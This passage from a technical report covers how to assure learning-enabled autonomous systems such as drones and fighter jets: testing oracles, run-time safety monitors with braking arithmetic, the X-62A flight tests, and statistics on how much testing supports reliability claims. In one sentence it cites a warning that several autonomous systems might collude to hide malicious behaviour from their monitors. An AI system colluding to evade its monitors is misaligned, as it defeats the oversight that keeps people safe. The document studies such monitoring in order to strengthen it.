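Tate and colleagues warn that the testbed itself will need testing, because its oracles, simulation models, interfaces for human participants and dependability cases can all contain errors or omissions. They do not expect that testing to be easy, and in 2016 they judged that the use of simulation with normative oracles was still at a very early stage.

A test team can check the oracle without knowing the ideal route. One way is to give it flights whose correct scores are already known. The team could record 100 flights on a surveyed range, including ten in which a safety pilot deliberately flew closer than 5 meters to a pole or landed with too little battery. If the oracle passes any of those ten, it has a fault. The team could also change one thing at a time. Moving a simulated pole closer to the path should never improve a flight's clearance, and doubling the energy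 used should never raise its score.

Simulated flights also have to resemble real ones closely enough for the results to carry over, and checking the scoring code can't establish that. The team has to repeat all these checks when someone changes the testbed, or it won't know whether a higher score comes from a better drone or a more lenient test.

Tate and colleagues suggest spreading the cost by developing and licensing test infrastructure that many programs can reuse. Repeated use would reveal more faults, but any remaining fault would affect every program that relied on the testbed.

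### The Boeing 787 transponder

Engineers sometimes build a rule from an oracle into the system so that it can check and correct itself in service. Tate and colleagues warn that this creates a new behavior, which needs a new external standard and new measurements. Their example is a fault in the Boeing 787's ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's position to air traffic controllers and other aircraft.

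In the reported case, a test checked whether the boundaries of data packets going to the transponder were correctly aligned. Developers built this check into the routine that handled misaligned packets, but set no standard for how well the routine should work and didn't monitor it during testing. So they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

Other accounts confirm the fault. According to FlightGlobal, citing International Civil Aviation Organization documents, Canadian controllers saw a 787 apparently stray up to 38 nautical miles from its planned track on July 1, 2014. The pilots insisted they were on course, and the aircraft then jumped back to its route on the controllers' screens. Boeing traced the problem to packets that contained the latitude or the longitude but not both. When this happened just after a turn, the transponder software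 extrapolated the old course until a complete position arrived.

The length of that delay mattered a great deal. If an airliner flying at 480 knots turns 30 degrees and its transponder keeps reporting the old course, the position error grows by about 4 nautical miles a minute and reaches 38 nautical miles in about nine minutes. An oracle that checked the age of the last complete position could have marked the system as failing long before then.

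In *Boeing 787 position flaw*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2016) also attributes the fault to positions split across packets. Starting with an Australian sighting on October 29, 2014, he counts 15 affected flights on seven aircraft by April 2015. In every case the aircraft was on its proper track. Boeing told FlightGlobal that the fault was not a safety concern, because radar and other systems gave controllers the positions they needed. Canada's air traffic organization still withdrew the reduced separation it offered other ADS-B aircraft from all 71 of the 787s then using its airspace.

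None of this confirms IDA's explanation of why testing missed the fault. FlightGlobal and Ladkin describe what went wrong in the aircraft but don't mention an oracle that developers had built into the software, and Tate and colleagues give no source for that claim. The explanation is plausible, but the case is firmer evidence that a system can handle bad data in a way that produces a worse error.

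The repair took years. Ladkin reports that, according to a design review and laboratory tests, a newer version of the software fixed the problem. But *Recent ADS-B Avionics Issues Observed in the United States* (2020), a paper from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes 787s with that newer version extrapolating their tracks. This was first seen in the United States in June 2016, on an approach to Los Angeles. The FAA does not say whether the cause was the same. In November 2018, its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required operators to check the software on every 787 and install new surveillance software. On September 9, 2020, nine months after the deadline, the FAA still listed 32 of the aircraft as denied ADS-B services.

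The drone's designers would face the same problem if they built the 5-meter clearance rule into its flight software as a monitor that acts during flight. The drone might brake correctly every time it came too close to a tree, and testers who looked only at clearance would see a perfect record. Testers would also need to measure how often the monitor stepped in, how quickly it responded and what the drone did next. If the monitor stepped in twice on every flight, the drone would stay out of the trees, but the clearance record would not show that its planner kept steering toward them.

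## Limits that hold whatever the system learns

A monitor that keeps a drone out of the trees is useful even if the drone's planner keeps steering toward them. The planner's parameters may be different next month, and nobody can test every version of it, but the monitor can stay the same and may be small enough for engineers to prove that it works. They can then show that the drone will stay within a fixed limit whatever the planner learns, without having to predict what that will be.

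### What a proof covers

A test shows what happened on one run, while a formal proof covers every state of a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. Tate and colleagues describe two main techniques. In theorem proving, engineers derive a property from the model's rules step by step, as in geometry. In model checking, software searches every state the model can reach for one that violates the property.

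Suppose an engineer models the drone's approach to a pole using its distance in whole meters from 0 to 60, its speed in whole meters per second from 0 to 10, and whether it is braking. That makes 61 × 11 × 2 = 1,342 states. A model checker can go through all of them almost instantly. It either confirms that the drone never reaches the pole while still moving, or prints a sequence of steps that leads to a collision.

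Adding ten wind strengths, five payloads and 20 battery levels would raise the total to more than 1.3 million states, and a planner with thousands of learned parameters would have far more. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) gives this growth as the reason formal methods are hard to scale. Modern model checkers can handle some very large models by treating similar states as one, but Tate and colleagues accept that others are too big to analyze in a reasonable time. Engineers can instead simulate such a system many times with random inputs and count the violations. This gives an estimate rather than a proof, and rare failures take many runs to find.

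No proof can establish that the model matches the world. If the model's brakes are stronger than the real drone's, the proof doesn't apply to the real drone. People also have to choose the property to prove. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) found that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that tools could check. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on three workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) add that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. They want developers to state what the argument guarantees, what it doesn't, and how sensitive it is to a change of surroundings.

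Engineers can avoid the problem of scale by proving properties of a small monitor instead of the whole planner. Tate and colleagues prefer to complete such proofs before deployment, because running them in flight could delay split-second decisions.

### Handing over control in time

Run-time assurance combines a learned controller with a checked monitor and a simpler, trusted backup. On the drone it could work like this, many times a second:

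1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as flying forward at 10 meters per second.
2. The monitor reads the drone's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle ahead.
3. A switching rule determines whether the backup could still stop the drone in time if the learned controller did the worst thing possible before the next check.
4. If the backup could, the command goes to the motors. If not, the backup takes over and brakes to a hover.
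5. The learned controller gets control back once the drone is a safe distance from the obstacle.

The rule has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable, so engineers work out a safe set, which contains every state from which the backup can still keep the system within the limit. A drone 5 meters from a wall and flying toward it at 10 meters per second has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the safe set because the backup cannot stop it in time.

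### The last moment for braking

Suppose the drone flies at 10 meters per second and can brake at 5 meters per second squared. The backup takes 0.2 seconds to respond, and the measured distance may be wrong by 1 meter. The switch must occur at least 13 meters from the obstacle, or farther if the learned controller can speed up during the delay:

| | Constant speed during the delay | Accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay |
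|---|---|---|
| Distance flown during the delay | 2.00 m | 2.04 m |
| Speed when braking starts | 10.0 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| Braking distance | 10.00 m | 10.82 m |
| Allowance for sensing error | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| Total | 13.00 m | 13.86 m |

In general, for speed v, delay t, possible acceleration a, braking b and sensing error e, the switching distance is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b + e

The delay t must include the time between checks as well as the time the sensor, computer and motors need. At 15 meters per second, the formula gives 27.8 meters, of which the drone travels 26.8. This total is within the 30 meters that the developer's collision case allows for an emergency stop.

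### Why the planner can change and the limit still hold

The formula for the switching distance does not contain θ, the planner's changing parameters. Its only assumption is that the planner commands something the drone can physically do, and it covers the worst such command. It therefore holds for the March parameters, the June parameters, and any parameters an adversary could cause the planner to learn by using kites.

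At each check, if the drone is in the safe set, the rule lets the planner continue only if the drone will still be there at the next check. Otherwise the backup takes over, which by definition keeps the drone in the safe set. A drone that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, however many flights it makes and whatever it learns on them.

The figure of 2 meters per second squared must come from a physical limit of the motors or from a cap that the planner cannot change. If testers took it from the hardest acceleration they had seen, the planner might later learn to accelerate at 4 meters per second squared. The switch would then have to occur 14.7 meters from the obstacle, and a monitor set to 13.9 meters would act almost a meter too late.

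The guarantee also rests on four assumptions that have nothing to do with the planner:

| Part | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The measured distance is within 1 meter of the true one | The sensor misses a thin wire, so the monitor never switches |
| Vehicle dynamics | The drone can brake at 5 m/s² | A tailwind reduces braking to 4 m/s², so the drone needs 16.6 meters |
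| Backup | It works when the learned controller has failed, and hovering is safe | Both controllers run on one computer, which crashes |
| Monitor | It calculates the right distance and acts within the delay | A coding error doubles the delay, so the drone needs 16.8 meters |

In the tailwind, a drone that switched at 13.9 meters could hit the obstacle at about 4.7 meters per second. The proof would still be correct, but it would apply only to a drone that can brake harder than this one.

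Learning can also undermine the guarantee if the monitor relies on an obstacle detector that keeps learning in service, because the sensing error may grow beyond 1 meter. The monitor should therefore have its own sensor that does not learn, such as a laser rangefinder. The planner must also be unable to alter the monitor's software or settings.

Tate and colleagues argue that engineers must verify the monitor and the switching logic by other means. A few lines of arithmetic are far easier to verify than a planner, though the sensors and motors still need physical tests. Tate and colleagues also warn that several autonomous systems might collude to hide malicious behavior from their monitors. A monitor that measures distance directly would be harder to deceive than one that relies on the drones' own reports.

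### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s to let engineers upgrade control software while a system was running. The new controller runs the system, and a simple, proven one takes over if the system nears the edge of its safe set. A bad upgrade then reduces performance somewhat but doesn't wreck the machine. The design also suits a learning planner, because the planner in effect upgrades itself on every flight. Tate and colleagues recommend Simplex and its variants when engineers cannot verify the main software in advance.

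ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies the idea to aviation. The first edition, in 2017, was for unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision covers aircraft systems more broadly. The standard deals with "complex functions", such as a learned planner, which engineers cannot assure by conventional methods. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft and switches control to a recovery function when the aircraft approaches a limit. Developers then concentrate their conventional assurance work on the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions. F3269 describes how to build such a system and gather evidence about it, but the aviation authority still decides whether to approve the aircraft. Developers also still have to find the right limits, such as the 13.9 meters in the drone example.

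F-16 pilots already fly with a safeguard of this type, the automatic ground collision avoidance system described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Flying into the ground had been the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness. The system doesn't need to determine why the pilot is flying at the ground, just as the drone's monitor doesn't need to determine what the planner has learned.

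### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The US Air Force has flown learned controllers on a full-size fighter, the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers modified to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022 the aircraft flew AI agents from four developers for Air Combat Evolution, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The Edwards Air Force Base article *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 test flights between December 1 and 16. The flights also tested agents from a second program, which practiced combat beyond visual range against a simulated opponent.

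In 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. In *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the program made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places those 21 flights before the dogfights, so the total number of flights may be higher.

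The agents had taught themselves to fight through billions of simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the simulations did not at first include rules against overloading the airframe, and developers added those rules before the live flights. Without them, an agent that had learned only to win could have broken the aircraft.

Several safeguards stood between the agents and an accident:

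- A system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s, monitored more than 200 limits. The Air Current, an aviation news site, explains that when the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot.
- The safety pilots could also disengage the AI themselves.
- The aircraft kept its original flight control computer, and the experimental software ran alongside it, according to Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight*.
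- Crews had rules for breaking off a fight, such as a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*.

The safety trips follow the pattern of run-time assurance, with stabilization and then a human as the backup. Because the limits did not depend on the agent, engineers could change agents quickly. Edwards Air Force Base reports that they switched agents in minutes and flew updated ones within hours. The Air Force Test Center's *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* puts the time for an update at as little as 14 hours in some cases. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the team rated all these flights "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. This suggests that a team can keep changing a learning controller without reexamining the whole aircraft each time.

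The flights are weaker evidence about the drone. Engineers updated the agents, so the flights were closer to tests of a series of frozen planners than of one that rewrites itself in flight. The last backup was also a human in the cockpit, and a drone out of radio contact has no human to take over. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is a good sign for the agents, but it also means the dogfights did not test whether a pilot could recover the aircraft from a bad maneuver. The program manager declined to reveal who won, citing classification, so outsiders can't judge how well the agents fought within their limits.

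*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A had not used real-world sensors, faced uncooperative opponents or flown missions other than air combat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an agent has since used a live infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a release about the same test campaign in April 2026, mentions separate tests of safety rules that keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. Real sensors matter for the monitor as well as the agent, because simulated data may hide the sensing errors that the safe set has to allow for.

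A future test could put another layer between the agent and the safety trips. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) examines a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft. A monitor reads the state of both aircraft and the network's commands, and intervenes to prevent a collision or to keep the wingman inside its permitted airspace. Safety trips and a safety pilot back up the monitor. Each layer helps only when it does not fail for the same reason as the others. If the monitor and the trips take altitude from the same faulty sensor, both may act too late.

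### What an intervention costs

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler form of run-time assurance, called Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot stood in for an AI and deliberately tried to break the limits. The team completed 14 test points over five flights.

An abrupt switch can take control away at a bad moment, so Guardrails blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

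command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h measures how far the aircraft is inside its safe set, and engineers choose β. If h were in meters and β were 0.1, the backup would supply less than 1 percent of the command at 50 meters, 37 percent at 10 meters and all of it at the boundary. Because the backup has full control there, the aircraft in the model can't leave the safe set. The proof requires that the main controller's commands don't jump when the aircraft's state changes slightly. A planner that turned left at one point and right a centimeter further on would not meet this condition, so its designers would have to smooth its commands or use an ordinary switch.

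The backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which keeps the aircraft out of a forbidden area ahead without breaking its altitude limits. The choice of backup affects how close the aircraft can get to that area before it must turn. A jet flying at 200 meters per second has a turning radius of about 2.4 kilometers at a 60-degree bank, but only 1.1 kilometers at 75 degrees. If it is heading straight for the boundary, it has to start the gentler turn more than twice as far away. The steeper turn subjects the crew to almost 4 g instead of 2 g.

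The aircraft stayed out of the forbidden airspace and between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, even when the pilot pushed against them, but it exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The team had capped the commanded load and proved that the limit would hold for a model in which the aircraft responds with a simple lag and never overshoots. The real controls behaved in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 test points as successes and say that a safety margin or a better model could remove the overshoots.

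Guardrails also had drawbacks in the flights. Near the altitude floor, it stepped in relatively far from the limit, which restricted the pilot in airspace that was still safe. When the pilot kept pushing toward a limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would have reduced the bobbing, but the team decided against it because it would have left the pilot with less control. In some tests, the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which limits on pitch and angle of attack might have prevented.

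Singletary and colleagues describe these drawbacks but do not measure how much they would reduce performance on a mission. Singletary heads a company that develops such safety software, so an independent measurement would be valuable. Researchers could run the same 1,000 missions in a simulator with and without the monitor, then compare success rates, flight times and the number of unnecessary interventions.

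The braking formula gives a rough estimate of how much sensing error slows the drone. With an error of 1 meter, the drone must slow to about 5 meters per second to fly within 5 meters of an obstacle ahead without triggering the backup. If the error were 3 meters, it would have to slow to about 3.2 meters per second. Searching 300 meters of narrow alleys would take 60 seconds with the better sensor and 94 with the worse one, so a more accurate sensor would save time as well as reduce risk.

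### Safe flights without photographs

Run-time assurance can keep a drone safe even when the drone fails its mission. Suppose a drone is sent to photograph a courtyard, but its planner has learned a route that leads straight at a tree. The monitor switches to the backup, which stops the drone and moves it back. The planner then regains control and flies at the same tree. If the drone arrives with 60 percent of its battery, uses 2 percent on each attempt and has to keep 20 percent for landing, it will return undamaged after 20 attempts without having taken any photographs.

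The monitor supports the safety claim that the drone will not hit the tree, but not the liveness claim that it will eventually get its photographs. Engineers could add a rule that makes the drone try another route after three interventions. That would help with this tree, but no fixed rule can guarantee success where every route is blocked or the wind is too strong. Designers can also make a drone safer but less useful, for example by widening every margin until it can no longer enter the courtyard.

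The authority therefore needs separate evidence that the drone does its job, such as mission scores from an oracle. That evidence goes out of date as the planner learns, even if the switching distance stays at 13.9 meters. A log of the backup's interventions can help show when this has happened. If the backup took over on one flight in 50 in March and one in two in June, either the planner has become much worse or the drone's surroundings have changed, even if the drone hit nothing in either month. Either change could be grounds for a recall.

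## How much testing supports a given level of confidence

Engineers can prove that a monitored drone will brake in time if its sensor detects the obstacle, but not how often the sensor will miss one or how often the drone will come back with its photographs. Testers have to estimate those rates by counting successes and failures over many trials, and the authority has to decide how many trials are enough.

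### Trials without a failure

Suppose a drone has the same probability p of failing on every approach to a pole, and the result of one approach doesn't affect the next. It gets through one approach with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that last number is very small, a drone that fails at rate p would hardly ever produce a clean record. Testers choose a risk α of being misled by luck, usually 5 percent, and plan enough trials to satisfy

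(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

If a drone completes at least ln(α) / ln(1 − p) test approaches without a failure, testers can have confidence 1 − α that its failure rate is below p. For p = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 2.99573 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the testers need 2,995 approaches.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials for 95 percent confidence | Trials for 99 percent confidence |
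|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below p takes roughly 3/p trials without a failure. The 500 failure-free approaches in the drone's dependability case therefore support a failure rate below about 1 in 167. Supporting the developer's claim of less than one collision per 10,000 flight hours would take about 30,000 hours without a collision. That is almost three and a half years of nonstop flight for one drone, or about six months for 20 drones flying eight hours a day.

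The 95 percent confidence level means that a drone that fails once in 1,000 approaches would pass the test by luck 5 percent of the time. The probability that this particular drone meets the requirement also depends on how likely that was before the test. A drone that fails once in 10,000 approaches, ten times better than required, still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 approaches and so failing the test. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 approaches. If they fix the fault and continue the old count, they are combining results from two different versions of the drone.

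The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers fly the drone at each of 299 poles ten times, and it always does the same thing at the same pole. Their 2,990 approaches contain only 299 independent results, which support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that a run fails when the previous run failed. Assessors can then check how much a claim depends on assuming that the trials are independent.

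The trials must also match the operational profile, which is how often each operating context occurs in use. If crews will make a tenth of their approaches toward a low sun and the testers made none, 2,995 approaches without a failure provide no evidence of how the system performs in those conditions.

### Software that must almost never fail

Some requirements are so strict that nobody could run enough trials. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center consider systems such as aircraft controls, which may be allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. They calculate that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy of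 the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

Testers usually fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also ask whether a program's rate of improvement could replace some of the testing. In an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

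Having two teams write the software separately doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 percent of one version's failures coincide with a failure of the other, joint failures will be 1,000 times more frequent. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

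The drone's collision claim is far less demanding. One collision per 10,000 hours is a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, within the range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ that Butler and Finelli describe as moderate reliability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

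Learning makes even a moderate target harder to test. Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure rate and note that a changing one needs more testing, because testers have to estimate it separately for each time of interest. Suppose learning makes a drone's planner worse, so that its probability of failure per flight starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every 1,000 flights. The drone has a 37 percent chance of completing 2,995 flights without a failure, but most of those flights would test earlier versions of the planner. By the end of them, the drone fails about once in 1,250 flights, and some 330 flights later it exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000.

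### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. They used the 2013 American fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives about 275 million miles. Driving this far without a fatality would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet was no deadlier than human drivers.

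Showing that driverless cars are somewhat safer than human drivers takes much more testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites the RAND study's figure of 4.97 billion miles to demonstrate a fatality rate 20 percent below the human rate. Over that distance, the human rate would produce about 54 fatalities and the lower rate about 43. With only a tenth of the distance, the expected numbers would be about 5 and 4, and chance could easily hide the difference.

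Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleets of the time would have to drive for tens or even hundreds of years to demonstrate their safety, so test-driving alone could not establish it before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma: cars released early might improve sooner and save more lives overall, but a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

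### Crash records from a driverless fleet

One company has since driven almost 275 million miles, but it did so largely by carrying passengers on public roads, after release. By June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. It publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers even this distance too short for a statistically significant result. Less severe crashes happen more often, so the comparison needs fewer miles:

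| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators must file with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. The figures for human drivers come from police records and traffic volumes in the same counties. They exclude freeways and are weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. That estimate is national, and local reporting may differ. The benchmark can't yet be adjusted for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

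Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods from its peer-reviewed papers, and published the data so that others could repeat the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has made its own comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. The institute's full study, *Rise of the machines*, limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined.

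Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

Injury figures are hard to compare because an empty driverless car has fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint covering all US operators that file crash reports, found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among crashes of comparable severity, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless ones and 66 percent of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their injury rate was 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap.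 Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

Deciding which minor crashes to count is difficult too. *Rise of the machines* relied on people to read crash descriptions, a method it calls unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model instead, but it classified 18 percent of the crashes in which an airbag deployed as too minor to report to the police, because the operator's description never mentioned the airbag. Jang also notes that researchers can calculate crash rates only for the few operators that publish their mileage. An authority that wants to use fleet records as evidence should therefore require operators to report miles as well as crashes.

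### One total for many versions

Waymo pools its driverless miles across all software releases. It explains that splitting the record by release would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles carry more weight because the fleet has grown. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so Waymo drove more than a third of its miles in the first half of 2026.

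The total shows how the service as a whole has compared with human driving. Using it as evidence about the latest release means assuming that release is at least as safe as the average of all the earlier ones. Suppose an old release drove 250 million miles with 0.5 injury crashes per million, and a new one has driven 20 million miles with 1.5 per million. The pooled rate is 0.57, close to the old release's rate, even though the new one is three times as dangerous. If testers used only a new release's own record, 10 million miles without a fatality would support only the claim that its fatality rate is below about 30 per 100 million miles, which is 27 times the human rate. Waymo doesn't use its pooled figures to approve releases. It says it evaluates each one beforehand by other methods and supports the decision with a safety case.

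When drones learn in service, pooling their test hours combines different planners as well as different periods. If 200 drones fly 150 hours each without a collision, they reach the 30,000 hours that the developer's claim requires. But suppose one drone has learned a habit that causes a collision every 100 hours, while the other 199 never collide. The fleet would still have a 22 percent chance of completing the test with no collisions. Its average rate would be one collision per 20,000 hours, well within the claim, although one drone was 100 times more dangerous than the claim allows. A fleet total can support a license for the fleet, but the authority also needs a limit on how much one drone can differ from the rest.

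### Adding evidence from before the trials

The zero-failure rule does not account for anything else the authority knows, including proofs about the monitor and the record of similar drones. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before the trials, and revise it as results arrive. A complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify that much detail, and when trials produce few or no failures, the details they made up can determine the answer.

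Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for less. An assessor states how confident she is, before the trials, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target ε. Call this confidence θ. The mathematics then considers every prior that agrees with her statement and uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. After a clean record, the worst case puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on failure rates just above the limit p. A much worse system would probably have failed already, while one just over the limit could survive many trials. Her confidence after n clean trials is then at least

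θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the drone, let p be 1 in 1,000 and the engineering target 1 in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues likewise set the target for driverless cars 100 times lower than the human fatality rate. For 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, the requirements are:

| Confidence before the trials that the system meets its target | Drone approaches without a failure | Car miles without a fatality |
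|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 755 | 69 million |
| 10 percent | 5,191 | 476 million |
| Zero-failure rule, with no prior | 2,995 | 275 million |

A strong prior reduces the testing needed by about three-quarters, so the authority should ask what it is based on. Zhao and colleagues would base it on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults, allowing for doubtful data. They expect the strongest support from simple safety subsystems that do not depend on machine learning. A proven run-time monitor can therefore reduce the number of test flights needed as well as prevent collisions.

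If the prior is wrong, the conclusion will be wrong too. Suppose the assessor starts 90 percent confident that the drone meets the target, but only 10 percent of comparable drones do. After 755 clean approaches she will report 95 percent confidence, when starting from 10 percent would have given 19 percent. The method doesn't require her to invent the detailed shape of a prior, but it doesn't check her value of θ either. An authority could require developers to repeat the calculation with several values of θ and show how low it can go before the claim fails.

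After a failure, a strong prior can also increase the amount of testing required. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a fleet has a single fatality and its operator wants to claim a rate below 4.12 per billion miles. The classical method requires 243 million miles. The conservative method, starting from 90 percent confidence, requires 3.88 billion, because a fatality is very unlikely if the fleet meets its target. Even a strong prior is not enough to support the most demanding claims. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that ultra-high reliability would require other evidence strong enough to justify very high confidence before road testing begins.

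Testers also need to record the type of each failure, such as whether a monitor braked for nothing or failed to brake for a pole. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the conservative method to logs that record failures without their type. It shows that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one question, such as whether the failure rate is below a limit, is not the worst case for another, such as what the average failure rate will be.

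Conservative Bayesian methods could also support a license that widens in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator starts with a small deployment and uses each period of safe operation to justify a longer or larger one. The early stages, when the evidence is weakest, expose few people to risk.

### Discounting old evidence after a change

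Evidence about an old version can support a new one, but an assessor has to lower her confidence to allow for the chance that the update did harm. Suppose she is 95 percent confident that the old version met its target and 90 percent confident that the update made it no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new version meets the target. In the worst case, her doubts of 5 and 10 percent don't overlap and add up to 15 percent, so she can be at least 85 percent confident that the new version meets the target. If the two beliefs are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent.

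One update therefore lowers confidence only a little, but the doubts accumulate. After five such updates, the guaranteed confidence is 45 percent, or 56 percent with independence. A drone that learns may change after every flight. Even if the assessor allows only a 0.1 percent chance of harm per flight, her guaranteed confidence reaches zero after 950 flights, and with independence it drops to 37 percent. No authority could manage a learning drone by judging each flight's changes separately. The authority needs either new trials at intervals or a guarantee that doesn't depend on the planner, such as the monitor's.

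Zhao and colleagues use the same discount to calculate how much new testing an updated car needs. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The additional fatality-free miles depend on how confident the assessor was, before any road testing, that the new version would be no worse:

| Confidence that the update did no harm | Further miles for the new version |
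|---|---|
| 100 percent | None |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |

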